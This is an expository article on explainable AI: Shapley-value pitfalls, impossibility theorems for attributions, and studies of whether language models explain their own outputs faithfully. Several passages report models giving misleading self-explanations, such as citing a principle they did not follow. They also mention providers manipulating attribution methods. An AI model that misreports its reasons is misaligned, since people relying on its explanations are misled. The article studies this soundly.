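People who receive an explanation of one output usually draw conclusions about others. If the loan applicant learns that her income contributed 2/3 to her approval, and her savings and guarantor 1/6 each, she may conclude that an income is nearly always enough. Her Shapley values don't support this. Consider the function

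g(a, b, c) = (2/3)a + (1/6)b + (1/6)c

Both f and g give 1 for the applicant, who has all three features. Her Shapley values, calculated relative to someone with none of the features, are also the same for both functions. But if a bank used g as a score and approved everyone with at least 1/2, it would approve someone with only an income, whom it would refuse under f.

Although g outputs a score and f a decision, two decision rules can also have the same Shapley values. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has an income or has both savings and a guarantor. If the applicant acquires her features in a random order, income gets her the loan in four of the six orders, and savings and the guarantor each do so in one. The Shapley values are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. Yet this bank approves people with only an income and people with savings and a guarantor but no income, and f refuses both groups.

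### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem affects every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output. It is linear, in the paper's sense, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

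Their user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by at most δ and the others stay fixed. For instance, would a slightly higher income raise or lower an applicant's score? The user looks at the attribution and answers "raise" or "lower", perhaps with the help of a coin. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test and measure any way of answering by two numbers:

- Specificity is the lowest probability of answering "raise" among all models in which the score rises.
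- Sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "lower" among all models in which it falls.

A perfect method would score 1 on both. Someone who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin scores 1/2 on both, and someone who always answers "raise" scores 1 and 0. The theorem is that, however the user interprets the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

so no interpretation is guaranteed to beat guessing. The theorem needs a feature that can vary continuously around its current value and a baseline that sometimes lies outside this neighbourhood. It also needs a class of models rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this last condition.

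The proof uses models that depend on a single feature, such as income. For these models, completeness and linearity imply that income's score equals the output at the applicant's income minus the average output over the baseline. The model's behaviour near her income doesn't determine that average, so changing the function further away can give the score any value.

Suppose the applicant earns €50,000 and the baseline is €20,000. One bank's score rises steadily from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.6 at her income, and keeps rising above that. Another bank's score rises from 0.2 at the baseline to 0.7 at €40,000, falls to 0.6 at her income, and keeps falling. Both banks would report an attribution of 0.4 for income, but a pay rise would raise her score at the first bank and lower it at the second.

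One such pair of models is enough to prove the theorem, so the proof doesn't show how often attributions mislead people. To study this, Bilodeau and colleagues used simple functions such as f(x) = ax² − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1. If the baseline is −0.8 or 0.8 with equal probability, the attribution is 0.36a − 1. The slope and attribution have opposite signs when a lies between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues give a range of 25% to 50% for functions of this type, but the rate depends heavily on the baseline. With the baseline fixed at 0.8, the attribution is 0.36a − 0.2, and its sign differs from the slope's only 2% of the time.

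They also tested real networks, training ten on each of eight datasets, five of them tables (such as credit approvals and chess positions) and three image collections. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing or decreasing the feature led to higher outputs and, in a separate task, whether moving it changed the output unusually strongly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

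People use attributions to predict responses, as these tests do, even though a contribution does not measure a response. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on survival. The theorem also shows that reading the same numbers more carefully would not always help.

Running the model is often a better way to answer a precisely stated question than using an attribution. Suppose we want to know whether raising a feature by up to 0.05 can ever change the output by more than 0.01, and we know that the output never changes faster than the feature. Two extra runs, at 0.02 and 0.04 above the current value, can settle this. If both give the original output, no point in the range can differ from it by more than 0.01. Bilodeau and colleagues note that complete and linear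 attributions can still fail on such questions, even when there is a limit on how fast the output can change.

Direct testing requires many runs when many features can change together. By one estimate, about 20,000 runs would detect a model's response to a ten-pixel watermark more than 90% of the time, under the same limits. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

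### What an explanation rules out

These theorems cover one family of attributions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* asks of any explanation whether it narrows down the model's behaviour on other inputs at all. Its November 2026 version starts with a class F of functions that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Seeing the output for an input x₀ reduces this class, and seeing the explanation may reduce it further:

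F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict for which the same explanation is correct at x₀

The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample S of inputs,

P( F_explain restricted to S is smaller than F_predict restricted to S ) > 0

"Restricted to S" means considering only the functions' outputs on the sample. An informative explanation therefore has some chance of ruling out a pattern of outputs that was still possible when the recipient knew only f(x₀).

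Under this definition, an explanation can be true without being informative. An "explanation" that repeats the output is perfectly faithful but excludes nothing. The gradient of a decision tree is nearly always zero, which excludes only trees with a border running exactly through x₀. Shifting such a border slightly can avoid x₀ without changing the tree's output on any sampled input, so the gradient is still uninformative.

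There are 256 yes-or-no rules for the three loan features, and 128 of them approve the applicant. Only six of those 128 give the Shapley values 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, so the values are informative by this definition. All six rules refuse an applicant with none of the three features, but for each of the other six kinds of applicant, some of the rules approve and others refuse. An explanation can therefore rule out 122 of 128 rules and still leave most of the model's other decisions undetermined.

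Background knowledge can help more than the explanation does. Suppose the applicant also knows that gaining an income, savings or a guarantor never turns an approval into a refusal. Of the 19 rules of this kind that approve her, only two produce her Shapley values. One is f, and the other approves everyone f approves, plus people with only an income and people with only savings and a guarantor. The two rules agree on everyone else, so she can be certain of the decision for anyone outside those two groups.

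### Which explanations are informative for which models

With continuous features there are infinitely many candidate functions, and whether an explanation excludes anything depends on how complex they can be. The main results of *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* are these, where SHAP means the marginal version:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
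| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even if their gradients have a maximum size; all polynomials | Functions whose gradients have a maximum size and a maximum rate of change; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
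| Anchor without exceptions | – | Trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different output | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth; functions of limited steepness, if the recipient also learns the score at that input |
| Nearest input with a different output | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

The proof for gradients shows why richness is a problem. Suppose g is any differentiable function with the same output as the model f at x₀. Given a finite sample of other inputs, a small enough ball around x₀ contains none of them. Inside that ball, we can replace g with f near the centre and join the two smoothly. The new function has f's gradient at x₀ but g's outputs on the sample, so knowing the gradient rules out no pattern of outputs on those inputs.

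If there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, we can use the gradient at one input to bound the output at nearby inputs. For example, if the slope at x₀ is 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit, the output must be at least 0.25 higher at x₀ + 0.5 than at x₀. A limit on the gradient's size alone doesn't guarantee such a rise, because the function can still oscillate. Adding (1/k) sin(k(x − x₀)) to a flat function gives it a slope of 1 at x₀ but never changes its value by more than 1/k.

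SHAP depends on much more of the function than the gradient does, so its failure is more surprising. Marginal SHAP values at x₀ depend on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one exact value with x₀. If features are continuous, a randomly sampled person almost never shares a value with x₀. A deep tree can put each sampled person in a tiny region of their own, and the outputs there can change without affecting the SHAP values at x₀. This argument doesn't apply to the loan table, where people often share values.

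An anchor without exceptions and a nearest counterfactual each reveal the model's behaviour across a whole region of inputs. The model gives the same output for every input that satisfies the anchor's rule, and no input closer than the counterfactual has a different output. In practice, though, anchor algorithms allow some exceptions, and most counterfactual algorithms use search heuristics that can miss a closer input.

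The result for anchors with exceptions also shows how strict the definition is. If 95% of the people who satisfy a rule get the same output, it is reasonable to expect that output for the next one. The anchor still counts as uninformative, because everyone in any particular finite group could be an exception. The paper considers only what a recipient can exclude with certainty, and leaves probable conclusions to future work. It accepts that uninformative explanations can still be good heuristics for debugging or exploring data.

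An explanation can also count as "informative" while revealing very little. A decision tree of depth three has at most eight leaves, and a counterfactual shows that one of them gives a different output. Fewer leaves then remain for the other inputs, which is enough to rule out some pattern of outputs in a large sample but would not help a refused applicant much.

### Do more explanations help?

The paper proves that if gradients, SHAP values or counterfactuals are uninformative individually, any finite number of them is also uninformative. The same holds for anchors with exceptions if their rules don't overlap. Each explanation can restrict the function on only an arbitrarily small part of the input space, so a rich class still contains functions that satisfy all the explanations and produce any given outputs on a finite sample.

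*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) shows that if a model's features don't interact, the SHAP values for every value of each feature can together answer the questions in the impossibility theorems, and any other question about the model. For example, take f(x₁, x₂) = cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. The SHAP value of x₁ is cos(2πx₁), which is 0 at x₁ = 1/4 even though the output there depends on x₁. Someone who saw the SHAP values for every value of x₁ would notice the dependence.

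Attributions can sometimes support conclusions about the model's behaviour on other inputs. But computing SHAP values at every point along a line of inputs takes many more model runs than computing the model's outputs there. Those outputs directly show how the model responds to one feature, whether or not the features interact.

Scientists also often average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and discard the features with low averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that discarding a feature can be a mistake even if its SHAP value is exactly zero for every real input. In an invented example, a model predicts a crop's yield, in tonnes above or below average, from the quarters of planting and harvest. In the data, farmers always harvest in the quarter of planting or the next one, and these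 eight combinations (in bold) are equally common.

| Planted in | Harvested in Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | **1** | **1** | −3 | −3 |
| Q2 | 3 | **−1** | **−1** | 3 |
| Q3 | −3 | −3 | **1** | **1** |
| Q4 | **−1** | 3 | 3 | **−1** |

For real crops, the planting quarter completely determines the model's output, while the harvest quarter alone does not. Yet the SHAP value of the planting quarter is zero for every real crop. For a crop planted in Q1, learning the planting quarter first moves the average output from 0 to −1, because the row includes two values of −3. Learning it after the harvest quarter moves the average from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel, so SHAP attributes the whole output to the harvest quarter. A scientist who discarded the planting quarter because of its zero value would lose the input that determines the output for real crops.

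The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the SHAP values, so that the data cover all sixteen combinations. The planting quarter then has a SHAP value of −2 or 2 for each unrealistic combination, and its average absolute value is 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can safely be dropped if its average over such shuffled data is low, and that this also holds for KernelSHAP's estimates. A high average is harder to interpret, because it may come entirely from combinations that never occur.

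Dishonest providers can exploit the same weakness by adjusting a model's behaviour on unusual inputs, as in the attack by Slack and colleagues on LIME and KernelSHAP. Researchers have also manipulated gradient-based and counterfactual explanations. The impossibility results still apply when the provider is honest, because an honest explanation of a complex model is consistent with just as many functions.

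### Are trained models simple enough?

The negative results cover every model in a class, including models with spikes and wiggles that training may rarely produce. The experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues give this possibility some support. The gradient did well on some tabular datasets, perhaps because networks trained on simple data are fairly simple themselves. It did poorly on images, which fits the common observation that the gradients of ordinary image networks look like noise. Networks trained to resist small changes in their input often have gradients that people can interpret. The theory of informative explanations can't yet confirm this link between robustness and interpretable gradients for images, because it covers only tabular data. It also leaves out text and language models.

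Enouen and Liu propose checking SHAP by training an additive model, which has no interactions, on the same data and comparing it with the full network.

| Task | Additive model | Full network |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly demand for rental bikes (error) | 17.4% | 6.59% |
| Type of tree cover (accuracy) | 72.4% | 80.4% |
| Species of bird in a photograph (accuracy) | 33.2% | 65.0% |

The full networks evidently rely on interactions in all three tasks, most of all for photographs. For bike demand, the hour has different effects on working days and at weekends, and allowing up to three features per term reduced the additive model's error to 6.23%. A large gap in accuracy between the additive model and the network is therefore good reason for caution. The absence of a gap is weaker evidence, because an additive model can match a network's accuracy on real data while the network behaves quite differently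 on other inputs. Comparing the two models' predictions, which Enouen and Liu also suggest, is a better check, but it too covers only the inputs compared.

Even if a bank uses a simple model, such as a shallow tree, an applicant who has no way of knowing this must allow for a complicated one. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old with a yearly income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account. The bank refuses her a loan and suggests a balance of $14,000. She finds a way to earn $5,000 more a year and expects to reapply successfully at 34. She is assuming that the advice will still hold when she is two years older, and that neither a higher income nor a balance above $14,000 would hurt her application. If the bank uses a random forest, any of these assumptions could be false.

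They propose that providers, who can examine the model, state the region in which an explanation holds. Their sample card is for a decision tree trained on German credit data. According to the card, a refused applicant will get the loan if she opens a savings account and saves 100 DM. Any larger amount will also work, as long as she doesn't open a checking account, and her housing and other credits make no difference. But the decision could change if she changes jobs or the number of her dependants changes. Günther and colleagues prove that a counterfactual with such a region is informative however complex the model is. The region could still be too small to be useful, but the applicant would see that from the card.

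The card for SHAP addresses a subtler mistake. Doctors who see on a plot that the SHAP values for age are higher for older patients may conclude that a patient's predicted risk would rise with age. But when age changes, the SHAP values of the other features can change too. Suppose one patient in five has chest pain during exercise, independently of age. Being old adds 4 points to the risk score of patients without this pain and subtracts 1 point from the score of those with it, for an average increase of 3 points. Among patients with the pain, the SHAP value for age is then 1 point higher for the old than for the young, even though the model gives the old a score 1 point lower.

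Günther and colleagues expose such cases by taking the 50 patients most similar to the one in question and varying each patient's age while keeping everything else fixed. They draw the largest and smallest resulting changes in the prediction as two lines around the SHAP plot. If the lines are close together, the doctor can read the plot roughly as the effect of age for patients like this one. If they are far apart, the plot doesn't show how the prediction would change.

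## Can language models say which inputs drove their outputs?

Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals come from separate algorithms that run the model on altered inputs. A large language model can also write an explanation itself. If a bank used such a model to assess applications, a refused applicant could ask it why and get an answer in plain English. The answer would contain claims about how the output depended on her application, and running the model on altered applications can show whether those claims are true.

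### What counts as a feature, and what counts as a change

The loan model's three features are obvious, but in a long text, somebody has to choose whether a feature is a token, a sentence, a whole document or a named factor such as the applicant's age. That choice limits what an explanation can reveal. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, describe a language model that had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb* and, in its written reasoning, attributed the choice to the show's fame. But when they moved the title from the start of the list to the end, the model picked the show in only 4 of 30 responses. Deleting titles one at a time would probably not have revealed this, because the cause was the order of the list.

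Removing a feature is also harder to define. Deleting a word can leave a sentence that makes no sense. Marking an entry as unknown may itself affect the output, because the input now shows that information is missing. Replacing the entry with another value keeps the text natural, but the result then depends on the new value.

Language models also usually choose each token at random, according to probabilities they have computed, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A different response after an edit therefore doesn't prove that the edit mattered. One solution is to sample many responses to both prompts and compare how often some behaviour B occurs:

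effect of the edit = P(B | edited prompt) − P(B | original prompt)

Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt. In one case, a model explaining some code misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's inputs to a and b, which doesn't change what the code does, reduced the mistakes to 1 in 30. Another approach is to keep the original response fixed and compute its probability after each edit. This needs no sampling but requires access to the model's probabilities.

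### Do models name the factors that mattered?

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested self-explanations on two tasks, each with 100 invented inputs. In the first task, a model read a client profile with 18 entries, such as age, financial goals and investible assets, and recommended one of 13 financial advisors. In the second, it rated the risk of a prompt from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky passages drawn from eight categories, such as profanity, requests for illegal advice and "jailbreaks" (attempts to get around a chatbot's safety rules).

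With every output, the model also had to choose from a fixed list the three factors that had influenced the output most, and rank them. When models got the same input again, about a quarter of the factors they named changed. When they named factors in their own words instead, about nine in ten changed, partly because paraphrases counted as changes.

Pawar and colleagues then gave each factor f two scores, normally from three trials each:

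PN(f) = share of trials in which changing only f changes the output

PS(f) = share of trials in which keeping only f preserves the output

PN measures necessity and PS measures sufficiency, so they resemble contrastive and sufficient reasons for one feature at a time. In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues changed an entry by replacing it with the most different value available, and kept only one entry by marking the other 17 as unknown. In the risk task, they deleted passages. They always kept the list of advisors and the ordinary request in the prompt.

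The study counts eight models: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. These are the averages:

| Measure | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between the model's order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Rank correlation between the model's order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| An uncited factor was more necessary than the weakest cited one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
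| An uncited factor was more sufficient than the weakest cited one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The correlations varied widely, from 0.014 for Haiku 4.5 to 0.755 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, both in the risk task.

The comparison with uncited factors is a demanding test. If no two of the 18 entries had the same score, three picked at random would pass it once in 816 times. Ties make it easier, and they are unavoidable because three trials allow only four different scores. Models did tend to cite more necessary entries more often, with a correlation of 0.903 between citation frequency and average necessity across the 18 entries. But the three entries a model cited were not reliably the three most necessary. The most necessary uncited entry had an average score of 0.70, close to the first cited entry (0.73) and above the second (0.58) and third (0.48). Choosing was easier in the risk task, because a prompt had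 at most four risks. Even there, models cited jailbreaks most often, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice had more effect on the rating.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose factors, but it did not steadily improve their order:

| GPT-5.4 reasoning effort | None | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out a more sufficient factor, advisor task | 76% | 60% | 48% | 40% |
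| Left out a more sufficient factor, risk task | 25% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Correlation with necessity, advisor task | 0.194 | 0.428 | 0.452 | 0.353 |
| Correlation with sufficiency, advisor task | 0.288 | 0.515 | 0.450 | 0.498 |

The wording of the question causes part of the mismatch. The prompt told models to give a single ranking after considering both whether a different value would change the outcome (necessity) and whether the factor alone would determine it (sufficiency). In the advisor task, the necessity and sufficiency rankings of the cited factors correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, so no single ranking could have matched both closely.

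The scores also treat factors one at a time, so an explanation that correctly named income and savings as enough for the loan approval would get no credit for naming savings.

How often the rating changes also depends on how different the replacement is. For two of the Claude models, replacing the first-cited risk with one from a contrasting category changed the rating in 71% of trials, while replacing it with a different example of the same risk changed the rating in 31%.

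The study does not test what happens inside the models, how accurately they explain themselves in their own words, whether explanations help readers, or whether the recommendations were good or fair. It counts a one-point change in the risk rating the same as a four-point change. Other tasks or real inputs could give different results.

### Can an observer predict the model from its explanation?

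Another test, counterfactual simulation, doesn't need a fixed list of factors. As *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) defines it, an observer sees an input, the model's output and the explanation, then predicts the output for a changed input. For example, an observer could predict that a loan applicant would still get her loan without a guarantor if the explanation were "Income and savings were enough", but not if it were "Income was the most important factor".

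Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much an explanation adds to what the observer could have guessed without it. They call this the normalized simulatability gain:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the NSG is 6/20, or 0.3. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative NSG means the explanations lowered the observer's accuracy.

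Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. In most of these datasets, the changed input was a real record that differed from the original in at most two features, which avoids the unnatural inputs that are a problem in removal tests. Five language models served as observers, and each tested model's explanations helped them predict its answers, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar test that also includes human observers, and Mayne and colleagues describe its results as positive.

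Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining errors. For Qwen3-32B, the NSG was 36%, while an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached 78%. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 35% and 91%.

For the ten models with reported figures, 6% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. But when the men and women were swapped, it swerved and killed the men.

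Explanations from other models provided about nine tenths of the benefit of self-explanations. When Mayne and colleagues replaced self-explanations with explanations from models of other families that had given the same answer, the NSG fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family. They interpret this difference as evidence that models have some access to their own decision-making that other models lack.

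Karvonen and colleagues got less favourable results with unusual behaviours in open-ended conversations. Five observers predicted whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour, and the models' ordinary explanations helped none of them. Training the models on explanations from earlier experiments helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the new explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. The two studies' results may differ because a long prompt offers many more possible reasons for a behaviour than the handful in a patient record.

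Models did poorly at first when asked directly how an edit to their input would change their answers. Karvonen and colleagues planted hints in questions, such as a professor's opinion, and asked two models whether their answers would change without the hint. Qwen3-8B said yes almost every time, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B rarely did. After training on about 40,000 claims with known results, both models predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations. In a separate test with two small models, however, each learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself, so the test gave no sign that the models had special knowledge of themselves.

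Language models can also explain other models. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run tools such as SHAP and explain the results in words. Its benchmark has three programs trained to play the survival game Crafter with different goals, and 41 scenarios, each with a user's question. An evaluator uses each explanation to make five predictions about what the program would do if some part of the game were different. The benchmark then runs the program to check these predictions.

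With explanations from ordinary agents, only 14% to 18% of these predictions were correct, although the explanations scored 0.99 out of 1 for fluency. With the strongest baseline, a dashboard of tool outputs, 20% were correct. Kim and colleagues' method splits a draft explanation into claims, tests the doubtful ones by running the player on edited game states, and removes or rewrites those that fail. This raised accuracy to 46%. Accuracy was 18% when the agent reflected on its draft without running the player.

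The 46% is not the share of true statements. Each explanation is tested on predictions based on its own claims, so one that makes a few simple claims may have an easier test. The method may also have an advantage because it checks claims with the same kind of edits that the benchmark uses.

### Which passages did an answer come from?

Many systems put retrieved documents into the prompt and have a language model answer from them. Context attribution scores each passage by its contribution to the answer. *ContextCite* (2024) does this in much the same way as LIME, by deleting random passages and fitting a linear model whose weights are the scores. According to *AttriBoT* (2024), which develops ways to estimate the effect of deleting each passage with less compute, the linear model predicts log(P/(1 − P)), where P is the probability of the original answer when some passages are missing. The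 method needs few altered copies of the context if only a few passages matter. *Tokengeist* (2026) puts the number of language-model runs at 64, compared with one for scores based on attention weights. It studies long conversations with agents, where an answer may depend on a message that itself depends on an earlier one, so it repeats the attribution from message to message. On one of its measures, *ContextCite* did better than the attention-based scores for two of four models on one set of conversations.

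*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes two common tests of such scores. They resemble comprehensiveness and faithfulness correlation, but use passages instead of words or features.

A linear model cannot represent how an answer depends on facts from two documents together. *SPEX* (2025) looks for such combinations of inputs, assuming that few of them matter. It handles about 1,000 parts of an input, compared with about 20 for earlier methods, and it reproduced the model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. *ProxySPEX* (2025) first fits decision trees to the language model's outputs, then finds the combinations in the trees. According to *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026), it is about as faithful as *SPEX* with one tenth of the runs. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*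 (2026) calculates the combined effects directly from the trees, avoiding a step where *ProxySPEX* discards small terms.

A model may cite a passage for something it had already learned in training, and deleting passages may not reveal this, however many runs are used. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether attribution scores can distinguish such claims from those that came from the passage. It used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen claim of one kind above a randomly chosen claim of the other, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Deleting one passage at a time gave 0.54 to 0.67 across six models. *ContextCite*, tested on one of those models, gave 0.51.

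The paper's explanation is that deleting a passage weakens the support for every possible answer instead of forcing the model to choose between them. A more direct test would be to change the fact in the passage and see whether the answer changes with it.

### Attributions built in by training

Most language models never learn what a missing token means, so tests that remove tokens rely on their behaviour in unfamiliar conditions. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, avoid this with a model called Steerling-8B. During its training, a mask replaces random tokens and the model learns to restore them, so masked text is normal input. The paper sets several conditions for a faithful attribution. One, called validity, is that the changes used to test it must be of a kind the model has met in training. Another, called agreement, is that the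 attribution must predict their effects:

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

Here ℓ is the model's score for a possible output token, Δℓ is the observed change in that score, Δ̂ℓ is the change the attribution predicts, and ξ is the permitted error.

Just before the output, Steerling-8B represents its internal state as a sum of contributions from named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder. The score of each output token is a sum of the same parts, so removing one concept's contribution changes the score by exactly the amount attributed to that concept. But this doesn't show which words in the prompt activated the concept, and a concept labelled "sports" may also carry information about gender.

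For input tokens, Madsen and colleagues use Integrated Gradients with the mask as the baseline. Only the two ends of the path from the mask to the real token seem to be states the model was trained on, although they describe the whole path this way. The points between the ends are mixtures of a mask and a word, which masking never produces. Masking one token and running the model again would avoid this problem.

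The loss in capability was moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

### SHAP on internal features

A sparse autoencoder is a network that translates a language model's internal activity into a long list of features, few of them active at once. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP*, tested whether SHAP can find the features that affect the language model's output. They trained classifiers to recognise positive and negative film reviews from such features in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's output. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

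For a small neural network classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method had rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with one another. SHAP's correlation with the size of the measured effects was only 0.28, and it did not reliably predict their direction. SHAP was fairly good at identifying the features whose activity had changed when Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence (AUROC 0.79), but barely better than guessing when they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment (0.52).

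This is good evidence against treating agreement between methods as proof. It is weaker evidence against SHAP, because SHAP explained the classifier while the interventions changed GPT-2, and the classifier and GPT-2 may depend on different features. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves that a classifier can miss an effect entirely if it doesn't read the positions in the text where the change occurs. Consistent with this, SHAP's scores matched the effect sizes better when Xie and Al-Moubayed changed only the last token, the one their classifiers read.

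### Self-reports and computed attributions compared

| Method | Cost for one output | Access needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | Part of the same response, or one more | Text only | Often leaves out a stronger factor, and can mislead |
| *ContextCite* | 64 runs | Token probabilities | Misses combinations, and hardly separates a passage's effect from prior knowledge |
| Necessity and sufficiency of all 18 client entries | 108 runs (18 entries, two scores, three trials) | Text only | Tests one factor at a time |
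| Automated investigation by Karvonen and colleagues | 5 to 15 edits with up to 30 responses each, about $1 to $2 | Text only | Can miss causes that nobody thought to test |
| Steerling-8B's concept scores | Little more than producing the output | A specially trained model | Don't trace a concept back to the prompt |

Self-explanations take far less computation than other methods that work with any language model, and they can include factors that nobody had listed in advance. Their reliability depends on the model and the task, and readers cannot judge it from the wording. Computed attributions have a definite meaning, and more runs can reduce their sampling error, but they cover only the features and changes that somebody chose.

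Researchers can combine the two by treating a self-explanation as a list of claims to test. At three trials per factor, checking whether three cited factors were necessary takes nine runs. Those runs would reveal a cited factor that made no difference by itself. Finding a more necessary factor that the model left out would take another 45 runs to test the other 15 entries.
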